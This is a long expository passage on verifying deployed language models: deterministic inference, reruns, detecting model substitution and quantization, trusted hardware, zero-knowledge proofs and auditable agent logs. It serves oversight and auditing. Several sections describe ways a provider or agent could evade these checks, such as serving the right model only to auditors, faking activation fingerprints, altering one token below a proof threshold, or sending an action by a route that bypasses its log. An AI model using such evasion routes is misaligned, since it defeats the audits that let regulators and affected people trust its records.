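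Batch-invariant software is slower because it can no longer choose the fastest way to divide up each sum. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds in the ordinary mode, 55 seconds in the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention step.

Developers adopted the idea the same month, when LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving models. The average slowdown was 34 per cent. Users can set a seed for each request, so they can repeat a run exactly even with random sampling switched on. In one test with 50 trials, a prompt gave up to 18 different outputs in the ordinary mode and only one in the deterministic mode. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

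The serving program vLLM has a similar mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* at first listed only recent NVIDIA chips, but the current documentation also lists older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel. The mode is still in beta, and whoever runs the server has to switch it on. The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch invariance into the software for its V4 models from the start. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a second way of computing attention that uses more cores but keeps the same order of additions, and reports that it adds negligible overhead when generating text.

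With other software, the slowdown can still be large. Zhao and colleagues measured the time to generate one more token for each of 32 requests, and batch-invariant computation raised it from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Their system, CoRun, took 32.6 milliseconds. It fills empty places in the batch with dummy requests so that the batch size never changes, which lets the chip use most of its normal, faster routines.

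In SGLang's deterministic mode, a single request that needs identical text can slow down all the others. When Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests, one of which needed identical text, the server's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text the fast way and then recomputes it in groups of a fixed size. If a token differs, the system discards everything after the last match and continues from there. Only requests that need identical text go through this check. With this method, the same eleven requests ran at 911 tokens per second, so lost speed is a weak reason for a provider to refuse exact reruns of a few important decisions. But the bank would have to ask for a deterministic mode before the model writes the letter. Switching it on after a complaint would make later runs match each other, but not necessarily the original.

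A deterministic mode may also not cover everything that varies on a server. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) changed the batch, how the server split a long prompt, whether it processed tokens together or one at a time, and whether it reused work from an earlier request. They then compared the model's raw scores for all possible next tokens, bit by bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode gave identical scores every time. With Gemma 3 4B, every vLLM and SGLang configuration they tried had mismatches under all four kinds of change. When they changed only how the prompt was split, vLLM's deterministic mode gave identical scores in none of 90 comparisons.

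This shouldn't cause too much alarm, because a tiny difference in the scores often leaves the text unchanged, and vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. Still, an outsider can't assume that a setting does what its name says. Qin and colleagues' own system, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons. A computer-checked proof shows that the server's scheduling and stored work do not affect the system's scores. However, the proof depends on some assumptions about the surrounding software, and the system runs on only one GPU.

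None of this guarantees the same text on different hardware. Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only if the weights, settings, hardware, software and division of work among GPUs stay the same, and Qin and colleagues set similar conditions. A regulator whose chips differ from the provider's may therefore get different output even if everyone is honest. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98 per cent of tokens still match if both sides use the same seed, so a test that tolerates some numerical noise can work where an exact comparison fails.

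Identical text isn't always desirable, either. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference, and Gond and colleagues note that creative work benefits from randomness. Deterministic inference can also hide how close a decision was. A model that refuses an application in 55 per cent of runs with random sampling would refuse it every time at temperature zero. To find out how close the decision was, the applicant would need the probabilities or many runs with random sampling.

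### Do repeated runs reach the same conclusion?

Different wording matters little if every run leads to the same finding. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, tested whether repeated runs do so on a realistic data analysis. They gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 3,718 records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. Each model had to write code to combine twelve yearly files, identify reappointments and compute the reappointment rate for each department and year. The code then had to test whether this rate rises or falls with the number of appointments, and draw a chart.

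Each model received the task both as a single prompt and as five separate steps. The researchers used four temperatures and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts. GPT-5-mini does not accept a custom temperature, so all its runs used the default.

Some runs produced no result. Gemini Flash 3 finished every time with the single prompt but never with the separate steps, because its code for the second step always looked for a file in the wrong place. Among the runs that finished, the estimated slope, which measures how the reappointment rate changes with the number of appointments, varied in size and sign. Even at temperature zero, identical requests sometimes produced different numbers.

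The conclusions varied much less. In most runs the slope was small compared with its margin of error, so the analyst would report no significant relationship, as a human analyst also did. A few runs with the single prompt crossed the usual threshold for significance, but none with separate steps did. If the true slope is about zero, the changes of sign are unsurprising, because small changes to the data can make the estimate positive or negative. The few significant results are more serious, because someone who ran the analysis once and got one of them would report a relationship that most other runs did not find.

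The estimates fell into clusters, which suggests that a few choices in preparing the data caused most of the variation. The instructions did not specify how to break ties when sorting the records or what to do with missing department names, and runs differed in how they handled both. The study covered only one task and one dataset, and the models could not look at their results and correct mistakes, as many AI agents now do. Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times and looking at the whole spread of results.

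Ten runs may not be enough to reveal that a finding sometimes reverses. If it reverses in a quarter of runs, all ten will still agree about 6 per cent of the time. An outsider who wants to check one published result should therefore ask for the code the model wrote. Running that code on the same data will normally give the same result without needing the model, and a reader can see which records the code left out.

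### What an outsider needs for a rerun

The loan decision is harder to repeat than the appointments analysis, because the bank's system uses the model itself to make the decision. Karvonen and colleagues say a verifier has to know the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, add everything around the model, such as hidden instructions, retrieved documents, stored memory, the available tools and the results those tools return.

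| What must stay the same | In the loan example | What may block it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and version | The model that answered on that day | The provider keeps the weights secret, or has updated or retired the model |
| Settings and seed | Temperature, numerical precision and seed | Nobody stored them, or users cannot set them |
| Full input | The policy, the bank's hidden instructions and the applicant's documents | The instructions are confidential and the documents are private |
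| Tools and outside data | A credit record that the software looks up | The record has changed since the decision |
| Hardware and serving software | The provider's chips and programs | Only the provider knows them |

The most basic obstacle is that only the provider can rerun a model whose weights are closed. An outsider can send the model new requests or ask the provider to repeat the old one, but either way has to trust the provider to use the same version. With open weights, outsiders can run the model themselves, but a large model needs a lot of hardware. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion weights, which take up about 470 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is nearly all the memory of six of the 80-gigabyte GPUs often used for such work.

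A provider may also change a model or the software around it without telling its customers. If a rerun then gives a different answer, the applicant cannot tell whether the bank misreported which model it used or the provider has since changed the model. Sometimes even the provider doesn't notice a change. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens from appearing, so some replies to English requests contained Thai or Chinese characters. If the bank's letter dated from those weeks, a rerun after the repair might not reproduce it, even with the same model name and weights.

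Rerunning the system is easier if the bank requests a fixed version of the model instead of the newest one and stores the version name with each decision. But this works only while the provider keeps that version running. Outsiders can no longer run a closed model after its provider retires it, and an applicant may contest a refusal years after the decision. Anyone who kept a copy of an open-weight model can still run it. A court or regulator could require providers to keep the weights of retired models for as long as people can contest the decisions, which would keep reruns possible without making the weights public.

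Systems that look things up while they work are even harder to rerun with the same output. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed cannot keep a webpage from changing. Suppose the bank's software searches the web for the applicant's employer. A month later, the company may have a new website or have gone out of business. Hydari and Iqbal suggest recording what each tool returned and feeding the recording to the system during the rerun. This works only while the rerun makes the same tool calls as the original. If one changed token leads the model to search for something else, the recording has no result for that search.

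Even with all of this in place, a rerun does not test whether the answer is right. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that returns zeros for every request, which is deterministic but useless. In the loan case, if the model refused the applicant because it mistook her gym membership for a debt, every rerun with the same hardware, weights, input, seed and order of additions would repeat the mistake and the unjustified refusal.

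## Can an outsider tell which model produced an output?

The bank asks for a model by name and gets text back, but the exchange doesn't show whether that model wrote the text. A provider can save money by answering some or all requests with a smaller or older model, which researchers call *model substitution*. It can also *quantize* the model by storing each weight in fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16. This reduces memory use and running costs but changes the outputs somewhat.

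The models that companies serve often behave differently from the versions the developers published. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 endpoints for *Model Equality Testing* (2024). An endpoint is an address at which a company serves a particular model. All 31 served versions of Llama, whose weights Meta publishes, and 11 gave outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's weights. Only two of the nine companies running the endpoints disclosed changes that could affect the outputs. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this connection and published their code and data, so others can repeat the tests.

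Such differences need not be deliberate. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many other companies serve them. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot complained that Kimi K2's performance varied between these companies and that users had no easy way to check it. Karvonen and colleagues cite results in which some vendors' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference version, judged by coarse statistics about when the model used tools. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings, but also reports subtler, widespread differences. Moonshot now offers vendors six checks, which together take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. It also sells access to its own version, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

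Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One was the bug that produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters. Another sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, almost four weeks later. The third, which Karvonen and colleagues had described as part of the character bug, dropped the most probable token. Anthropic's tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read. At least two of the faults lay in the software that runs the model, so checking only the weights would not have found them.

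### Comparing many outputs

An outsider with black-box access can collect answers from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether both sets could come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a *two-sample test*. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and collected about ten answers per extract from each side. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions at which both had the same token. From the average share of matching positions, they computed a distance between the reference R and the endpoint E:

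$$D=\bar k(R,R)+\bar k(E,E)-2\,\bar k(R,E).$$

Suppose two reference answers match at 30 per cent of positions on average, two endpoint answers at 34 per cent, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 24 per cent. Then D is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.16. If the same model had written all the answers, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

To check whether chance could explain a D of 0.16, the auditor can shuffle the answers into two random piles many times and compute D for each shuffle. If the real D is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the auditor treats the difference as real. An honest endpoint then fails about 5 per cent of the time, and this rate is the β defined earlier.

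The *power* of a test is the probability that it reports a difference when there is one. Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against the altered models they tried, so it would miss a typical alteration almost a quarter of the time. It was much weaker when the only change was storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. When one model was swapped entirely for another, the test always caught it, except between some members of the Llama family, where its power was about 75 per cent. Each audit of a commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar.

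A failed test shows that the outputs differ, but they may not be worse. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. A pass is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to resellers of access to well-known models and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from the official version on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that a pass would not have proved that the reseller was providing the official model, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

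Honest providers also differ from one another. They choose their own temperature, penalise repeated words or add hidden instructions, usually without documenting it. An auditor who loosens the test to allow for these differences may no longer detect a substituted model. *API-TAIL* (2026) examined a provider that answers 10 per cent of requests with another model. With 200 requests and thresholds that allowed for normal variation, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test had no power to detect the substitution. A separate check with ten answers per prompt gave the same result.

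API-TAIL instead uses the fact that a provider's settings shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model adds a few outliers. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how improbable each answer is under it. She then finds the temperature at which the batch as a whole looks typical and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable. The endpoint fails the test if there are more of these than normal settings would explain.

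Across 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9 per cent. Power to detect 10 per cent substitution was at least 69 per cent in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test setting, but zero in one, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. A provider might well make that kind of swap. The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, so the method does not work for closed models.

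### One-word answers

Very short answers can also identify a model. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 in all 30 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) built fingerprints from such patterns by asking 165 models ten simple questions, each in four languages. Collecting the 326,047 answers cost $34. To test whether an endpoint serves the model its provider claims, an auditor compares its answers with those from a trusted source of that model and rejects the claim if they differ by more than a set threshold.

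A lower threshold catches more substitutes but also rejects more honest endpoints. At the threshold where the rates of missed substitutes and rejected honest endpoints are equal, both were 7.3 per cent with all 40 questions and 10.6 per cent with only eight questions, each asked about 15 times. In a large survey where one endpoint in ten serves the wrong model, error rates of 7.3 per cent would mean that about four in ten rejected endpoints are honest.

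Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of companies that supposedly served the same model. In ten pairs, the two companies' outputs differed more than those of the closest 5 per cent of pairs of different models. This threshold is low, because 95 per cent of pairs of different models exceed it. Updated weights, permitted quantization or caching could also explain the differences. Bruckner reports them as statistical deviations and does not allege fraud. The study had to leave out models that always reason before they answer, because their one-word answers come from a different process.

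Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge may work even better. *KBF* (2026) used them to detect all 155 substitutions it tried, and it raised no false alarms in 16 controls with no substitution. With so few controls, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17 per cent. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses random-generation prompts and also estimates the share of requests sent to a substitute.

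A cooperative provider can make identification easier. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hidden mark in the short summaries of reasoning that some services show next to an answer. An auditor draws up a secret word list for each model, trains an add-on that makes the summaries favour those words, and later counts those words in the summaries that users receive. This tests only the summary, and a provider could use a different model to write the answer.

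### Replay with a shared seed

Comparing distributions can't show which model wrote a letter that the bank has already sent, because it requires the auditor to send new requests. A regulator who has the weights and the seed can check the letter itself. She feeds the finished text into her own copy of the model and checks, at each position, whether the model would have chosen the same token. This avoids generating the letter again, which often fails because of rounding. It is also faster, since a model can process finished text three to five times as quickly as it generates new text.

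Karvonen and colleagues' version, Token-DiFR, builds on a common way of drawing tokens. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a *logit*. The software adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. Temperature scales the noise and the seed fixes it, so a regulator who knows both can recreate it. The Token-DiFR score is the gap between the token v that should have won by her calculation and the token p that the provider reported:

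$$\delta=(\ell_v+T g_v)-(\ell_p+T g_p),$$

where ℓ is the logit, g the noise and T the temperature.

Suppose the only possible tokens are "approve", with a logit of 2.0 and noise of 0.1, and "refuse", with a logit of 1.8 and noise of 0.5. At temperature 1 the totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the model should output "refuse". If the provider reported "refuse", the score is 0. If it reported "approve", the score is 0.2.

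A single score of 0.2 proves little, because rounding can produce it. With the model Qwen3-8B, about one token in a thousand scored that high even in honest runs. With a 4-bit version, one token in a hundred scored about 1.4 or more. Most tokens from the 4-bit version still match, so the regulator has to average the scores of many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues report their results as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from the altered model scores higher than a randomly chosen batch from an honest run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For a 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest model they tested, the AUC was 0.9993 with 300 tokens.

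However, a regulator who makes accusations needs a low false-alarm rate. When the researchers counted only thresholds with fewer than 1 per cent false alarms, the figure was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 0.61 with 30. A one-sentence refusal is therefore too short to reveal quantization, but a few dozen letters together would probably be enough.

Small changes to the settings can be harder to detect. When the honest runs came from several types of chip, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on this model, even with 10,000 tokens. It could do so reliably when the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider.

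The seed also makes cheating harder. Some simpler tests check only the tokens' average probability. A provider can fool them by serving a quantized model and lowering the temperature until the average looks right. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, this method fooled one such test but not Token-DiFR.

At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so an outsider with open weights doesn't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies this way that served Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Groq's outputs were close to those of the reference version, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three companies' outputs differed more, but two of those companies used an older format for passing conversations to the model, which probably explains much of the gap. A provider could evade this test by serving the right model only at temperature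 zero, since it can treat an auditor's requests differently from a customer's.

### Why activation fingerprints prove less than they seem to

A model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, for each token. The provider can compress some of them into a short *activation fingerprint* and send it with the text. The verifier runs the text through her own copy of the model and compares the fingerprints. This test requires no seed and works with far less text. Karvonen and colleagues' version detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 after two tokens.

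Such a match shows only that running the named model on the text reproduces the fingerprints. The provider might have written the refusal by hand or with a cheaper model, then fed it through the named model and recorded the activations. The fingerprints would match perfectly even though the named model didn't generate the refusal.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that a cheat would still have to run the correct model, and so would lose the savings that made cheating attractive. That is partly true, but they also report that processing finished text is several times as fast as generating it, so a provider with a very cheap substitute could still save money. A provider that wants a particular decision might not care about the cost.

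### Trusted hardware

Providers of closed models will not hand over their weights, so outsiders need a way to check computations they cannot repeat. One option is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a chip designed so that even the machine's owner cannot change what runs inside it. When a program starts there, the chip computes its *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The chip then signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the program she expects. This procedure is called *remote attestation*.

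Large models often do not fit into the protected memory. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose running the model on the provider's ordinary chips and checking parts of the work afterwards. A language model computes its output in successive stages, called layers. The provider records the intermediate results between groups of layers and sends the customer their hashes, so it cannot change the results later without being noticed. The customer then chooses some groups at random, and a protected area of the provider's processor recomputes them and compares the results with the recorded ones, allowing for rounding. The customer learns whether they match but never sees the model's weights.

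The outsider now has to trust the chip instead of the provider's word. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this means trusting the manufacturer's keys and built-in software, as well as the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets indirectly. Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on the protected area from their work.

Hardware support is also incomplete. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, but Song notes that attestation based on confidential-computing GPUs does not cover the Amazon and Google chips. Jin and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it needs protection only on an ordinary processor. Finally, someone has to verify that the program with the expected hash does what the provider says, because the chip will also sign the hash of a flawed program.

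### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip maker. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone verify that a claim is true without learning anything else. Song's November 2026 system applies such proofs to answers from closed models.

The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short code computed from the weights, the hidden instructions and the sampling rule. The code reveals none of these, but the provider can't later switch to different weights and still match it. The model then answers requests as usual, while the software records intermediate results. The provider commits to this record too, and a hash of the commitments determines which parts of the computation to check. For each part, the provider proves that the result follows from the committed weights, allowing for normal rounding. Anyone with the request, the answer, the commitment and the proof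 can verify this on an ordinary computer.

Checking only random parts keeps the cost down. If a share σ of the work is bad, each check misses it with probability 1 − σ, so k independent checks catch it with probability

$$1-(1-\sigma)^k .$$

If a tenth of the work is bad, 44 random checks will find at least one bad part with probability 1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.99. This probability doesn't depend on the total amount of work, so the same number of checks is enough for a short letter and a long report. But if only 1 per cent of the work is bad, the probability falls to 0.36.

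A provider could also keep changing something trivial in its record until the hash selects only good parts. With 44 checks and a tenth of the work bad, about one attempt in a hundred would succeed. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and requires the chance that any of them succeeds to be below 2⁻⁴⁰. Meeting that limit takes 691 checks in each of three pools if a tenth of the work is bad. If half the work is bad, 105 checks per pool are enough, because 2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹.

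FlashProve-Next uses the looser setting by default. It accepts an answer even if just under half of the computation in a pool is bad, or if just under half of the tokens break the sampling rule. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money are much cruder. Sending a request to a cheaper model, for example, makes essentially all of the work for that answer bad. Lowering the limit to one tenth is possible but makes proofs about 6.6 times as expensive.

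This is a reasonable defence against providers that cut costs, but the loan applicant's result may depend on one token, "refuse" or "approve". A provider could run the right model in full, then change that token and stay far below the limit, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee. The commitment shows that the proven answers all come from the same model, but not that this model is the one the provider advertised. Outsiders who want to know how good the model is therefore have to test it through answers that carry proofs.

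The main obstacle to these proofs has long been the computing time they require. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, after 986 seconds of preparation. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, not counting preparation. Many earlier systems also produced proofs for a simplified version of the model that used whole numbers. The real model rounds differently, so an honest provider could sometimes fail to produce a proof.

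Song's system checks the arithmetic that the provider's chips actually perform. In calibration runs on five models, it wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million blocks and rows of calculations. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds on a GPU at a less demanding setting with 153 checks, but that model has only 0.6 billion weights, about 1/400 as many as Qwen3-235B. For a model with 30 billion weights, Song has so far demonstrated only one component of the proof, with the relevant weights made public. A regulator might reasonably demand a proof for a few contested decisions, but it is too early to expect one with every answer from a large model.

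### Who can use these methods now?

Zhou, Luo and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of the security of AI services in *From Models to Services* (2026). They found no cryptographic or hardware protection that customers could adopt by themselves against a dishonest provider. They also compared seven groups of standards and regulations, and none covered, from the customer's side, whether a service delivers the model it promised. Outsiders who get no help from the provider are therefore mostly limited to comparing outputs. The loan applicant can't easily do even that, because only the bank can send requests through its account.

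The bank is better placed because it could write a fixed seed, a commitment or attestation into its contract, and a regulator could require the bank to do so. Passing any of the tests below is evidence that the right program ran, but none of them checks whether the program's answer is correct.

| Method | What it needs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing many outputs | New requests and a trusted copy of the model | Other models, strong quantization | Occasional substitution, close relatives of the model |
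| One-word fingerprints | A few hundred short requests and a trusted source for comparison | Many substitutions, very cheaply | About one substitute in 14 at the equal-error threshold |
| Replay with a shared seed | Weights, seed and sampling rule | Quantization and many sampling errors, with enough tokens | Small changes of temperature when the chips differ |
| Activation fingerprints | Weights and a little extra data per token | Quantization, within a few tokens | Text that another model or a person wrote |
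| Trusted hardware | Protected chips and the hash of an approved program | Changes to the program or weights that the hash covers | Attacks on the chip, flaws in the approved program |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A public commitment and a proof with each answer | Bad work above the chosen limit | Bad work below it, such as one changed token |

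## What can logs establish?

The regulator also wants to know whether a bank employee looked at the applicant's file before the refusal went out. For that she needs a *log*, a record of events that software writes while it runs. Neither running the model again nor proving which model wrote the letter would show whether an employee had looked at the file.

Logs matter even more for an *agent*, a model that acts through tools instead of only returning text. Suppose the bank lets its model open documents, look up credit records and send letters. Each of these actions is a *tool call*. The program around the model, called the *harness*, carries out the calls and usually writes the log.

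### What an agent's log contains

Logs today typically cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose storing eight things for each action:

- the tool call that the model proposed
- the rules that checked it, and their verdicts
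- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- what the command changed or returned
- the documents and earlier results behind the action
- the versions of the software involved
- who asked whom, if one agent passed work to another

They leave out the model's written reasoning, which may not show why it acted anyway.

A detailed log can still be hard to use. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The system logged its tool calls, but auditors could not match them to applications. Fixing this meant changing each tool's interface so that every call carried a case number. The system also applied an outdated policy, so it put customers through checks they no longer needed. Auditors can recognise such errors only if the log includes the policy version.

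A log may also contain enough information to reproduce a decision but not to judge it. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a payment with a fraud score of 0.72. The threshold for review is 0.75, so the payment goes through and later turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator can reproduce the decision from the score and the threshold, but to judge whether 0.75 was sensible for that type of payment, they need to know what the people who set it considered.

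### Turning "everything is logged" into a checkable claim

A company that promises "everything is logged" has not said whether that means every tool call, message or email, what period the log covers, or what second record it can be compared with. If an agent took 1,001 actions and its log has 1,000 entries, an outsider may not be able to tell from the log alone that one is missing.

Zhao calls a claim about an agent *auditable* if it meets the earlier requirements, with the policy, scope, records and decision rule fixed in advance. The claim must state the policy's version, which actions and period the claim covers, and who writes each record. The auditor must be able to obtain these records.

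For a claim that every action in scope met a policy, the decision rule has three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the records demonstrably cover every action, and each action met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds, and the auditor names the missing record.

To support the claim that every external action is logged, Zhao would have the auditor compare the agent's log with a record that must capture every external action and that the agent does not write. The auditor has to check each against the other to find both actions missing from the log and log entries for actions that never happened. Even then, the auditor cannot rule out an action that appears in neither record.

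### One claim about emails

In an invented case from Zhao, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under this policy, before the email goes out, a signed-in person must approve a *grant*, which is a permission that names the recipient and identifies the attachment by its hash. This version is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once.

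Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent writes one of them. Other teams in the firm run the systems that produce the other two, an authorization server that issues the grants and logs them, and a mail gateway that logs every email leaving the firm. Zhao then varies the auditor's evidence in five steps.

At first she has only the agent's settings. They show that the agent is allowed to email any address and that someone has configured an approval step, but not what the agent sent. She therefore can't tell from them whether the claim about March is true.

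Next she gets all three records for an email sent on 4 March. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three records, so this email met the policy. To support the claim about the whole month, she would need the same evidence for all the other emails.

On 6 March the agent sent an attachment to a press address. Its log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but neither that log nor the server's records a grant. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, this one email contradicts the claim about March. The user may well have clicked "yes" and meant it, but P-7 requires a grant, and the only evidence of the click comes from the agent's own interface.

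For another email, the agent's log again lists no grant, but this time the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. Zhao says the auditor should report the lost log as a separate finding, not as a violation of P-7. That is logically right, but it gives firms a reason to lose awkward records. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle whether there was a violation. A regulator could reduce that incentive by penalising the loss itself.

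In the last step, the agent's log has a valid signature and an intact hash chain (explained below). It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypasses the log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. A checker can't reach a verdict on the fourth email until another record shows who sent it.

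### Why the agent's own log is not enough

Zhao proves that three conditions are necessary for the verdict "supported". All three proofs use the same idea. Two versions of March could leave identical records. In the first, every email had a grant. In the second, the agent also sent an email without a grant and did not log it. An auditor who sees only these records has to give the same verdict in both cases. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the first case and "supported" would be wrong in the second, so the verdict has to be "undecidable".

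The auditor therefore needs an independent record. If the agent and its operators write everything she reads, there could always be a violation they didn't log. A gateway log solves this because the extra email would appear there.

She also needs *authorization bound to the details of the action*. If the server had recorded that a person approved an email, but not who the recipient was, the record would be the same even if the person had approved an email to the firm's lawyer and the agent had sent it to a journalist. Zhao does not conclude that people should confirm every action, since that may lead them to click without thinking. Approval for a defined batch of actions is just as checkable. But no approval shows what the person understood, just as the bank's log might show that an employee had the applicant's file open for forty seconds, but not that she checked the debts.

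The auditor needs to know that nobody has changed the entries since they were written (integrity) and that none are missing (completeness). If the agent leaves out an email, the signatures on all the other entries remain valid.

A claim is therefore much easier to contradict than to support. One email and a complete list of grants can contradict it, but supporting it requires records that would have revealed any violation.

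The proofs follow almost directly from the definitions. They are mainly useful for working out which records an auditor should ask for. They assume that the independent records are accurate and that the audited party cannot alter them. In the email case, all three records belong to the same firm, so an auditor who distrusts its management would want a record from outside it. Zhao has not yet tested the method on real agents.

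### What a hash chain exposes

Many logging systems protect their entries with a *hash chain*. Each entry $e_i$ gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},e_i).$$

Here H is the hash function, and the chain starts from a fixed value, $h_0$. Suppose the bank's log has five entries. The software loads the payslips (1) and the bank statements (2), the model returns a refusal (3), the letter goes out (4), and an employee opens the file (5). The bank wants it to look as if the employee opened the file before the letter went out, so someone swaps the last two entries. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find that the hashes stored with those entries no longer match.

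But the bank can also recompute the chain, because the formula contains no secret. It can swap the entries, calculate new values for $h_4$ and $h_5$, and present a log that passes verification. To prevent this, someone else has to hold a *checkpoint*, which is a copy of the latest hash. If the regulator received $h_5$ on the evening of the decision, the bank cannot find a different history that leads to the same value. The hash is only 32 bytes long and does not reveal the entries.

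A checkpoint is also necessary to detect deletions from the end of the log. If the bank deletes entries 4 and 5, the first three still form a valid chain, but their last hash does not match the regulator's $h_5$. Entries written after the latest checkpoint are unprotected.

| What happens to the log | Chain alone | Chain with an outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits, deletes or swaps earlier entries and leaves the later hashes alone | Exposed | Exposed |
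| Someone edits an entry and recomputes all later hashes | Not exposed | Exposed, if the checkpoint covers the entry |
| Someone cuts off the end | Not exposed | Exposed, up to the checkpoint |
| The operator shows different versions to different people | Not exposed | Exposed, if both compare with the same checkpoint |
| The software never writes an event down | Not exposed | Not exposed |

Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted and swapped entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, without recomputing the later hashes. The hash chain alone exposed every change except the edit and deletion at the last entry, because no later hash depends on that entry. Only an outside checkpoint exposed a second, internally consistent version of the log. They state that they do not aim for completeness, because their system cannot protect events that never reach it.

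### Logs that lose events

A log can lose events even when no one is dishonest. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the example of an agent that asks to refund $450. A control program allows the refund and the agent pays it, but the database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries. When the database restarts, the remaining chain of entries still verifies, but it contains no record of the refund.

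Shaw reproduced this by crashing a database that confirmed entries before they were safely on disk. In five runs, seven decisions disappeared after the agent's side had received them, and every chain still passed verification. The remedy is to save each decision permanently before returning it, and to return nothing if the save fails. Shaw tested this design in 70 runs, nearly all with a deliberate fault such as a crash, a network failure or a full disk. None of the 125,112 decisions the program returned was missing from the log.

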